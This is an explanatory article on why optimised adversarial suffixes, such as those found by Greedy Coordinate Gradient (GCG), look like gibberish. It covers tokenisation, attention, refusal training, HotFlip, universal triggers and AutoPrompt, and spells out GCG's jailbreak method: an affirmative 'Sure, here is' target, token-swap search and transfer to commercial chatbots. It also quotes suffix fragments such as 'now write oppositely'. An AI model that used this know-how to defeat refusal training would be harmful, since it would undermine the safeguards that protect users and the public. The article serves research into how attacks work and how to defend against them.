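# Why optimised adversarial suffixes look like gibberish

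## Tokens, embeddings and refusal training

An adversarial suffix is a string of characters added to the end of a request to make a language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. A program usually finds these strings by trying many small changes and keeping those that make the model more likely to comply, and the result tends to look like gibberish. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made such suffixes widely known with a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

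Suppose a company has trained its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user types "Tell me who the murderer is", and the chatbot refuses. The user then sends the same request followed by about twenty fragments of text, including half an English word joined to a programming command, an unmatched closing bracket, a Portuguese syllable, a backslash and two quotation marks in a row. None of the fragments mentions the novel or asks for anything. This time the chatbot begins its reply with "Sure, here is who the murderer is" and then gives the name.

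In their 2023 experiments with requests for dangerous or abusive material, Zou and colleagues left the user's words intact and changed only the text after them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the work, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, adding a suffix makes an affirmative reply more likely. A given suffix can still fail on a given request.

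### From text to vectors

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token may be a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary.

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a body of text into a new unit, and repeats. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single units and rare words are still in pieces. In the paper's toy example, the text contains only "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure learns to join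 "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and also "e" and "r" at the end of a word. The tokenizer can then split "lower", which never occurred in the text, into "low" and "er". Later tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can encode any string, including a misspelling or a row of brackets.

The merges depend on frequency, not meaning, so a vocabulary collects many miscellaneous strings. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, examined vocabularies from 32,000 tokens (Llama 2) to 256,000 (Gemma) and found bits of usernames, variable names from code and leftover parts of longer tokens. The vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, contains "rastructure" because the tokenizer forms it as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure" (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *GlitchPatch*). Twenty tokens drawn at random from such a vocabulary would already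 look much like an adversarial suffix.

The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token, by looking up its row in a table. In the notation of *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the tokenizer maps a prompt to indices $t_1, \dots, t_T$, and the table turns those into vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ of $d$ numbers each. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, used $d = 512$ and added further numbers to mark each token's position. Large models use vectors with thousands of entries. Training sets the table's entries along with the model's other adjustable numbers, its weights.

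The look-up works for any sequence of tokens, even one that makes no sense. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, stops at an unmatched bracket, but a language model has an embedding for the bracket and for whatever token follows it. Zou and colleagues define a model as a mapping from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ different sequences of twenty tokens. People will only ever write a tiny fraction of these, but the model produces a distribution for every one.

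Language models can often answer sensibly when the input is a token sequence unlike any they met in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut ordinary test questions into tokens in ways the tokenizer never would, for instance "cat" as "c", "a", "t". Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance under random cuts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. Models without chat training did badly. Their answers often fit the question but were misspelled ("I aam glade"), apparently because the models were continuing the text in the same style. Chat training prevented this, mainly by separating the user's message from the reply. This could also explain how a chatbot gives a fluent answer after an unreadable suffix, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments changed how the text was cut and left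 its meaning intact.

Some tokens do cause trouble on their own. The tokenizer and the model learn from different collections of text, so a vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data and whose embeddings barely changed during training. In 2024, Land and Bartolo asked models to repeat suspect tokens and typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. The problem persists. Tang and colleagues report failures on 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8-27B, but they also counted tokens that a model could not spell or whose letters it could not count, so their higher figures reflect a broader test rather than a decline in the models. The model still computes a reply to these tokens, but the reply is less predictable.

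### Attention, the residual stream and the chat template

The embeddings start out separate, one per position. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions, and it does so by weighted sums. From the vector at position $i$ the model computes a "query"; from the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a "key" and a "value". It multiplies query and key entry by entry, adds up the products, scales the result, and converts the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. Position $i$ then collects

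$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector from position $j$. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, the position receives 70% of the first value vector, 20% of the second and 10% of the third. Vaswani and colleagues blocked all weights on later positions, so in a language model information only flows forward. Quite different sets of vectors can have the same weighted sum, and the sum alone does not reveal which set produced it.

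A model repeats this operation in many layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer runs several attention heads side by side. Between the attention steps, other components transform each position's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. A suffix token can therefore influence the reply only if attention heads at later positions collect information from it and add that to the streams at those positions.

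Which positions come later depends on the format of a chat. The model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which distributes open models, explains that software wraps each message in control tokens that mark who is speaking, and usually adds a marker for the start of the assistant's reply. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers differ between models, even between two chatbots built on the same base model. Here, "chat template tokens" means the fixed tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, which matter most to researchers who study suffixes.

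The tokens are then in the order request, suffix, chat template, reply. A user typing into an ordinary chat window controls only the request and the suffix. Because the template tokens come after the suffix, their residual streams can collect information from it, and the model computes the probabilities for the reply's first token from the stream at the last template token. The streams at the template tokens also carry a good deal of information about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers inserted the template tokens again partway through a reply, the vectors at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless content far more cleanly than the vectors at the reply's own tokens did. This held in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and several other model families.

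### How training teaches refusal

A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly from the web, which gives it no particular habit of refusing. Developers add that habit afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example requests with the replies they want, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, people or other models score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A third method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse replies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an example of reinforcement learning for safety. The team had the small model Qwen3-4B write eight replies to each of many harmful prompts, and dropped the prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, because they offered no contrast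 to learn from.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows the open model OLMo 3 7B through its training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.9% for the finished chat model. Supervised fine-tuning alone had brought the rate down to 3.0%, and preference optimisation then raised it again. Developers also have to avoid training a model to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Olmo 3* (2025) tests for this with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that are worded like unsafe requests.

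Fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than adding a separate rule for the model to consult. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes safety behaviour as trained into those weights, and cites studies in which further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, weakened it. A company can also screen the model's output with an external filter, which *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, describes as a second kind of safeguard alongside tuning. Adversarial suffixes like those GCG finds work against the refusal trained into the weights.

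*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) argues that what a model has learned about safety appears chiefly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of its reply, which determine whether it begins with something like "I cannot" or something like "Sure". A GCG search targets this choice, because the loss it lowers measures how improbable a compliant opening is for the model.

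The examples that teach refusal are almost all ordinary language. WildJailbreak is one of the few safety-training sets that outsiders can inspect, and *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes its contents. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plainly harmful prompts and 50,050 harmless ones that resemble them. Another 82,728 harmful and 78,710 harmless prompts are adversarial, which here means that they disguise a request in ordinary sentences, such as a story or a role to play. The training pairs the harmful prompts with refusals. Companies with closed models seldom publish their training sets, so it is only a reasonable guess that their refusal examples are also mostly ordinary language.

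### Perplexity

"Gibberish" so far has meant text that people cannot read. Perplexity gives researchers a number for a related property, how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}.$$

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 1/10, the product of the probabilities is 1/10,000. The perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If each of the four tokens has a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity is 10,000. A single improbable token has a limited effect, since three tokens at 1/10 and one at 1/10,000 give a perplexity of about 56. It takes a long run of improbable tokens to reach the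 thousands.

The figure depends on both the text and the model, so a different model will give the same text a different score. It measures only how probable the text is under the model. A token with a probability of one in a million still has an embedding like any other, and attention heads can give it as much weight as they give a common word.

Researchers have used these tools to ask three connected questions about adversarial suffixes. The first is why a search that only lowers a loss ends on strings that no person would write. The second is why a model that learned from ordinary text responds to such strings at all, and why its answer is fluent and compliant when one might expect confusion. The third is what this implies about the training that was supposed to make the model refuse.

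## 2017–2023: How gradient search came to produce unreadable suffixes

The searches that produce adversarial suffixes grew out of a shortcut for fooling text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues looked for small changes to a news report that would make a classifier misclassify it. Their classifier read text one character at a time and chose among world news, sports, business, and science and technology. In one example, changing one letter of "mood" moved a report about the Soweto township from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

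Trying every possible change to a report of 500 characters, with an alphabet of 70 symbols, would mean running the classifier about 35,000 times to choose one substitution. HotFlip runs the classifier once and then uses a computation called the backward pass to get the gradient, a list of numbers showing how steeply the loss rises or falls as each number in the input increases. From the gradient, a program can estimate the effect of every possible substitution at once. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders have only for open models.

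### The first-order estimate

Let $e_x$ be the embedding of the current token $x$, and $e_w$ the embedding of a possible replacement $w$. Hold the rest of the text fixed and treat the loss $L$ as a function of the vector at this one position. Close to $e_x$ the loss behaves almost like a sloping plane, so for a small step $\delta$

$$L(e_x + \delta) \approx L(e_x) + \delta \cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $e_x$ and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Swapping $x$ for $w$ is the step $\delta = e_w - e_x$, which gives

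$$\text{change in loss} \approx (e_w - e_x) \cdot g.$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate for characters, using one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the slot for the current character and a 0 in every other slot. A substitution subtracts 1 from the old character's slot and adds 1 to the new character's, so the estimate is the gradient's entry for the new character minus its entry for the old one. The two versions agree because multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one row of the table. HotFlip looked for the largest increase in loss, since its loss measured how badly the classifier did on the correct answer. Later searches for triggers and suffixes measure the loss on an output the attacker chose, so they look for the largest decrease.

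Suppose embeddings had only two entries, the gradient were $(1, -2)$ and the current token's embedding were $(0, 0)$. A candidate with embedding $(-1, 1)$ scores $(-1)(1) + (1)(-2) = -3$, and one with embedding $(1, 1)$ scores $(1)(1) + (1)(-2) = -1$. A search that lowers the loss ranks the first candidate higher, even if it is a stray closing bracket and the second is a word that would complete the sentence. The neighbouring tokens do influence the gradient, because the model computes the loss from the whole text, but the formula has no term for whether a candidate could plausibly follow the word before it.

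The estimate can also be wrong about the loss itself, because a token swap is usually a long step and the loss curves away from the plane. Suppose that in the two-entry example the true loss at a point $(a, b)$ were $5 + a - 2b + (a - b)^2$. The loss at $(0, 0)$ is then 5, and the gradient there is still $(1, -2)$. For the candidate at $(-1, 1)$, the estimated loss is 2 but the true loss is 6. For the candidate at $(1, 1)$, both are 4. The search would therefore pick the first candidate, which raises the loss, over the second, which lowers it. Much of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from better ways of coping with this error.

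### Readable attacks with HotFlip

HotFlip's own output stayed readable because the program could change at most 10% of a text's characters, and on average it needed to change only 4.18% to fool the classifier. Crowd workers sorted the altered reports almost as accurately as the clean ones, with median accuracy falling from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Swapping whole words required stricter rules. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes what the review means, so a classifier that changes its label has made no mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they protected common function words. The attacks that met these rules read naturally. One replaced "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review. But with one or two swaps per review, the team could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled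 correctly. The same gradient estimate could produce readable text, but the rules that kept the text readable ruled out nearly every attack on this classifier.

### Triggers that work on any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text alone and put a short string in front of it. They wanted a single string, a universal trigger, that would push a model towards a chosen output on any input. They therefore minimised an average:

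$$\min_{t_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,L(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{\text{adv}}; t))\,\big].$$

Here $t$ is an ordinary input, $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the trigger, $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ means the average over many inputs. The search began with a repeated filler such as "the the the". It used the first-order estimate to list promising replacements at each position, and kept the sequences with the lowest loss on a batch of real examples.

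For a classifier of film reviews, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The phrase is odd partly because the researchers barred words that express approval or disapproval. Without that rule, the search could have returned an ordinary negative word, which would have been an uninteresting result. The ban removed the readable solutions and left the search to find whatever else the model associated with bad reviews.

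Other triggers were ordinary words. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Among pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, putting "nobody" in front of the second led one model to label 99.43% as contradictions. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the models' training data, so the search had found a shortcut there. For a model that answers questions about a paragraph, the trigger for "why" questions contained the word "because", which often comes just before the answer to such a question.

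The trigger for GPT-2, an early language model, resembled the later suffixes more closely. Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make racist text probable, and the search returned six word fragments that they call "nonsensical". Of the 100 continuations they read, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. They end the paper by calling for grammatical triggers, which would be easier to interpret and harder to spot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later attempt to build natural-sounding triggers, describes the earlier ones as ungrammatical and easy to detect with simple checks.

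Wallace and colleagues also ran the search from several random starting points and found triggers with similar losses, so more than one string worked. When they shuffled the tokens of the question-answering triggers, the average success rate dropped, but the best shuffles came close to the original. Word order therefore affected the success rate, but several orders worked and none had to be grammatical.

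### AutoPrompt and unreadable prompts with a useful purpose

Gibberish also turned up in work unrelated to attacks. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) studied what BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in a blank in a text, had learned before being fine-tuned for a task. For film reviews, they placed a few trigger tokens between the review and the blank, and searched for tokens that made words of praise probable in the blank after a positive review and words of blame probable after a negative one.

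Because the first-order estimate was inexact, AutoPrompt used it only to draw up a shortlist. At each step, the program ranked the whole vocabulary by the estimate, ran the model on each of the top candidates, and kept the one that did best. The most successful tokens for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, the model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt ("this movie was", followed by the blank).

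The same method retrieved facts from BERT. It ranked the right answer first for 43.3% of the questions, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. For questions about the position an athlete plays, the search produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Shin and colleagues note that this string is ungrammatical but contains sports-related words. They list the lack of interpretability among the method's limitations and say that a person would have struggled to invent the best prompts.

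BERT and RoBERTa had no training in refusal, so unreadable strings like the later suffixes can steer a model even when there is no safety training to defeat. The optimised strings were also not random with respect to the task, because the search tended to keep words related to the subject while losing the grammar that would have joined them into a sentence. This is expected when the score depends only on the answer in the blank.

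### What GCG optimises

By the spring of 2023, researchers were running similar searches on larger models. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced ARCA, which searched for a prompt and the model's output together. They suspected that the first-order estimate gets less accurate with distance, as in the curved example above, so they averaged gradients taken at several random tokens. They wanted to find surprising failures before a company released a model, such as French words that led GPT-2 to continue in English.

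Chatbots with refusal training were harder to attack. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023) argued that alignment techniques that ignore optimised inputs were unlikely to eliminate the risk that someone could make a model misbehave. But *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023) reported that automatic searches over text had so far failed to break such models reliably.

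GCG's objective is to make the model begin its reply with an affirmative sentence that repeats the request. In the invented case of the detective novel, the target would be "Sure, here is who the murderer is". If the tokens of that opening are $y_1, \dots, y_H$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid \text{request},\, \text{suffix},\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

With a shortened opening of four tokens and no suffix, the model might give the first token a probability of 0.001, because it is about to refuse, and the other three 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 once the affirmative word is in place. The loss is then about 7.8 (using natural logarithms), with 6.9 from the first token. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged reduces the loss to about 1.6.

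Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of an answer instead of a complete answer because a request can have many acceptable answers, and a fixed one would tie the suffix to a single request. They relied on the model to keep complying once it had begun. They included the request in the target because aiming for "Sure" alone would allow suffixes that replaced the request, such as "Nevermind, tell me a joke".

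The sum in the formula runs over the tokens of the reply. The suffix appears only on the right-hand side of each probability, as text the model has already read, so the loss does not include the probability of the suffix itself.

### How the search runs

GCG starts from a placeholder suffix, typically a row of exclamation marks, and improves it one token at a time. One backward pass estimates how the loss would change for every possible token at every position, which comes to 640,000 swaps for 20 positions and 32,000 tokens. The program shortlists the most promising tokens for each position, picks some of these swaps at random, and runs the model on each altered suffix to compute its real loss. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and repeats the process with a new gradient.

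In his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) explained why the method he helped to develop uses the gradient only to make the shortlist. A gradient describes the effect of adding "a little bit of a token", which nobody can do in a real prompt, and it is a poor approximation of the effect of changing a whole token. The researchers changed only one token per cycle because the gradient might no longer be a useful guide after several changes at once. According to Kolter, they did not optimise the vectors directly, as a soft prompt does, because such a search ends at vectors that correspond to no token, which a user cannot type into a chatbot.

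AutoPrompt had used nearly the same steps as GCG. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements there, while GCG compares replacements across all positions. Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much this mattered. Neither method checks whether the new token fits with the tokens around it.

GCG also dropped the rules that had kept HotFlip's texts readable. Zou and colleagues attribute the late arrival of such attacks partly to the field's earlier focus on classifiers. To show that a classifier is wrong, a researcher must leave the text's true category unchanged, and a string of junk proves little. A chatbot that should refuse a dangerous request should refuse it whatever else the message contains, so any added text counts as a fair test. The attacker therefore no longer needed the text to look natural.

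### The results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their collection of 500 harmful statements and 500 harmful requests. In one experiment, they optimised a single 20-token suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chat model, the suffix worked on 88% of the original requests and 84% of the new ones, compared with 36% and 35% for AutoPrompt. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weaker safeguards, both methods worked on at least 98% of the new requests. A reply counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, so successful replies were not necessarily correct or useful. Deciding whether a reply met this standard sometimes took human judgement.

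A harder test required the model to output an exact harmful statement. GCG succeeded for 88% of the statements on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. Two other gradient methods, PEZ and GBDA, which work with continuous values and convert them into tokens, never succeeded on either model.

The finding that attracted the most attention was that the suffixes transferred to other models. The team optimised suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them with 388 requests on commercial chatbots whose weights they could not see.

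| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the right-hand column, the attacker gets several tries at each request. The most widely repeated figures come from this column, though the paper gives somewhat different numbers for the same models elsewhere, such as 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The PaLM 2 row is not strictly comparable with the others because the team also generated eight replies per attempt and counted a success if any of them complied.

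Zou and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the pattern. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it to some extent a copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image attacks had already shown that they transfer better between a model and its copies. Zou's team also suspected that Claude's chat interface screened messages before the model saw them. Later researchers have disputed how widely the attacks transferred.

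These results come from models that companies have since replaced. The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about its findings before publication and expected the published strings to stop working. By December 2023, Kolter thought the companies had done little beyond blocking one exact string that had appeared in the press.

### Why nothing in the search preserves fluency

The web article *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, describes GCG's suffixes as "mostly nonsensical". Three features of the search help explain this, some more than others.

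The most important reason the suffixes are unreadable is that the loss contains no term for fluency. If two suffixes make "Sure, here is" equally probable, the loss is the same, even if one is a polite sentence and the other is a string of brackets. If the brackets give even slightly lower loss, the search selects them. Researchers could have included a fluency term. Jones and colleagues added perplexity to some of their objectives, and other groups later built searches for fluent suffixes.

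*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward that ignores readability can lead to gibberish even without token swaps or gradients from the model that reads the prompts. The experiment looked for short prompts that would improve a model's performance on tasks such as classifying reviews. The prompts were written token by token by distilGPT-2, a small language model, with an added layer trained only on how well the other model then did its task. Although distilGPT-2 had learned to continue ordinary text, the prompts tended to come out as "ungrammatical gibberish", in the paper's words. The classification prompts were only two or five tokens long and the tasks were harmless, so the result carries over to GCG only by analogy, but it makes it hard to blame gibberish on noisy gradients alone.

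Changing one token at a time also makes fluent text harder to reach, because the words of a sentence depend on one another and a rewording often has to change several of them together. To get from "the dog barks" to "many dogs bark", a search must change all three words, and whichever it changes first, the result is ungrammatical: "many dog barks", "the dogs barks" or "the dog bark". A search that scored grammar would have to accept worse sentences before reaching a good one. GCG does not penalise the ungrammatical versions, and it has no step that would repair them once the loss is low.

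The search starts from a row of exclamation marks, which makes gibberish even more likely because a new word has no phrase to complete. The search places the first word among punctuation, picks the next for its effect on the loss with the first already there, and may replace either in a later cycle. Changing one word at a time can still produce readable text. HotFlip's word-level attacks did so by starting from a real sentence and rejecting swaps that would have spoiled it.

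The last feature is a matter of numbers. Fluent strings are so rare among all possible strings that a search indifferent to fluency has almost no chance of ending on one by accident. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about $10^{90}$ different forms. To count the fluent ones, suppose that at each position about 30 tokens would continue the text plausibly. The number 30 is an assumption, equivalent to a perplexity of 30. That gives

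$$30^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{29}$$

fluent suffixes. This is an enormous number, but it is fewer than 1 in $10^{60}$ of the total. The conclusion barely depends on the assumption. With 300 plausible tokens at each position, the fluent share would still be less than 1 in $10^{40}$.

Even if fluent suffixes were much more likely to work than gibberish, most working suffixes could still be gibberish. Suppose that every fluent suffix worked, and that only one unreadable suffix in $10^{50}$ did. There would then be about $10^{40}$ working unreadable suffixes and $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ working fluent ones, a ratio of more than ten billion to one.

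### What the count leaves unexplained

If working suffixes are scattered widely among all strings, the count above explains why a working suffix is likely to be unreadable. It doesn't prove that any unreadable suffixes work, which the calculation assumed. All $10^{90}$ strings might have left the refusal in place, or confused the model so badly that it answered with more gibberish. The count also doesn't explain why a model responds to such strings with a fluent, compliant answer, which depends on the model itself.

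In the 2023 experiments, GCG ran for 500 cycles and tested 512 altered suffixes in each, or about 256,000 in all. That was often enough to find a working suffix, even though it is a tiny fraction of the $10^{90}$ possibilities. Working suffixes may be fairly common, or they may be rare but surrounded by a loss that slopes towards them from many starting points, so that a search can follow the slope. The failures of the other methods favour the second explanation. With the same target and the same number of tokens, GBDA and PEZ found suffixes that worked on at most 1% of new requests to Llama 2, which would be surprising if almost any junk were enough. According to the project page for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automation allows people to create "a virtually unlimited number" of attacks. This is consistent with a very large number of working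 suffixes, although nobody had counted them.

### Readable fragments in the 2023 strings

Some of GCG's suffixes were partly readable. Zou and colleagues printed only parts of the strings to limit harm, and one part contained the words "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure". This is close to a plain instruction to do what the loss rewarded, which was to begin with "Sure" and repeat the request. The team found this striking because the search had started from an arbitrary string and followed very noisy gradients. They contrasted it with attacks on image classifiers, where the optimised changes usually mean nothing to a person.

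They also noticed, without measuring it, that suffixes optimised on several requests and several models were more likely to have some recognisable structure. That would make sense if ordinary instructions affect many models in the same way, while a quirk of one model's weights is useless against the others. But another typical string contained only a vague phrase about sentence grammar and colons, and they acknowledged that the clearest example might be one of only a handful of possible prompts.

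In his talk a few months later, Kolter said that "now write oppositely", or something close to it, kept appearing in the optimised strings. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already discovered that a model would often answer a forbidden question if they told it to give the opposite answer afterwards. The search had found the same trick independently. Kolter concluded that the space of useful token sequences might be smaller than it looks, which gave him some hope of limiting the attacks.

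Chance alone is a poor explanation for a phrase that recurs. In a string of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, a particular sequence of three tokens would begin at a given position about once in $3 \times 10^{13}$ strings. The loss must have favoured those words, presumably because the model processed them much as it would in a normal request. The team did not report how many of its suffixes contained readable phrases, or how well the suffixes worked without them. The fragments therefore show that a search can find a meaningful instruction, but not how much of a suffix's effect comes from its readable part.

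## 2021–2026: The view that a suffix is a combination of embedding vectors

Only some of GCG's suffixes contained readable phrases, so these phrases cannot fully explain how the suffixes work. A common suggestion is that the tokens act as vectors. A bracket, a syllable and a piece of code are unrelated as text, but their embeddings might combine inside the model to have the effect of an instruction.

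The idea appears mostly in talks and forum discussions, usually without a precise account of which vectors add up to what. Kolter came close to it in his 2023 talk. After explaining how a model turns tokens into vectors, he said that "it is possible that these weird random sequences mean something", but he did not claim that a string amounts to a single vector. Forum commenters have suggested, as an unproven theory, that some suffixes exploit crosstalk between concepts whose vectors are almost at right angles.

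A footnote in *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which predates GCG, comes closest to stating this view formally. It notes that a set of probabilities over words at a single position in a prompt corresponds to a weighted combination of the words' embeddings. For example, a blend of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" is a point between the embeddings of the two words. The footnote does not extend this to a string of separate tokens.

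### Three versions of the claim

The most modest version of this view is that the search scores tokens by their vectors, not their meanings. GCG shortlists swaps with an estimate taken from HotFlip that uses nothing about a token except its embedding. The model that then tests those swaps also receives each token only as an embedding. But training tends to give similar embeddings to words with similar uses, so a search over vectors can still find words that fit the topic, as AutoPrompt did with its sports vocabulary.

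A second version is that attention adds up the contributions of the suffix tokens. This is also a matter of mathematics. In the first layer, an attention head computes the value vector at position $j$ by multiplying the embedding $x_j$ by a fixed table of weights $W$. (This leaves aside position markers and a rescaling step.) A later position $i$ then collects

$$\sum_{j} A_{ij} W x_j = W \sum_{j} A_{ij} x_j.$$

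The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the embeddings, which the head then transforms as a whole. Within one head of the first layer, a suffix does act as a combination of embedding vectors. From the second layer on, the vector at each position contains the results of earlier layers, including information from other tokens. The heads still compute weighted sums, but the sums no longer divide neatly into one term per token.

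The strongest version of this view is that the whole suffix represents one meaningful vector, so that twenty unrelated tokens together mean, for example, "please answer in full". The formula does not imply this, because a suffix can enter many different weighted sums. GPT-3 has 96 attention heads in each of its 96 layers, which gives 9,216 sums at every later position. To support the claim, a researcher would have to show that some of these sums resemble those produced by a readable instruction, and that the resemblance causes the model to comply.

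### An invented example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings have only two entries, and that a model complies if the suffix contributes the vector $(2, 2)$. The suffix has two tokens. One candidate is a readable phrase whose tokens have the embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. They add up to $(1, 0.5)$, which falls well short. The other candidate is a pair of unrelated tokens, and

$$(2.5, -0.5) + (-0.5, 2.5) = (2, 2).$$

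The unrelated tokens are each about 2.55 from the target, while the tokens of the readable phrase are 2.24 and 2.5 away. Comparing each token with the target separately would therefore favour the readable pair. The unrelated pair succeeds because each token is too large in one entry, and the other token's negative value in that entry cancels the excess. A search that measures only the total would select this pair, however odd the two tokens look together.

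A plain sum is not what attention computes, however. Attention weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the unrelated pair gives $(1, 1)$, which is half as long as the target but points the same way. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the result is

$$0.8\,(2.5, -0.5) + 0.2\,(-0.5, 2.5) = (1.9, 0.1),$$

which points almost straight along the first axis, about 42 degrees away from the target. With the same weights, the readable pair gives $(0.8, 0.1)$, which is about 38 degrees away. The unrelated pair now has the worse direction of the two.

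This is a problem for the plain sum but not for the broader idea. GCG computes the loss by running the model, so it tests every candidate with the weights the model actually uses. If the weights stayed at 0.8 and 0.2, a search could instead choose tokens at $(2.5, 1)$ and $(0, 6)$, whose weighted sum is exactly $(2, 2)$. In practice the model computes the weights from the tokens, so replacing one token can change how much weight every other token gets. A suffix that depended on its weighted vectors adding up in this way would probably be fragile. Consistent with this, *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that removing or replacing one token disabled over 70% of successful gibberish prompts.

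The target is also much easier to hit in two dimensions than in a real model. A plain sum ignores order, so the $10^{90}$ or so possible suffixes of twenty tokens have fewer than $10^{72}$ different totals. Llama-2-7B uses vectors with 4,096 entries. Splitting the range of each entry in half divides the space into $2^{4096}$ regions, or about $10^{1233}$, so nearly all of them contain none of these totals. The embeddings of twenty real tokens therefore cannot add up to an arbitrary vector, even roughly.

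The totals could still match a target along one direction, or a few, because $10^{72}$ of them lie extremely close together along a single line. If suffixes do work as combinations of embeddings, they more plausibly push the model's vectors along a few directions that affect refusal than reproduce a complete hidden sentence.

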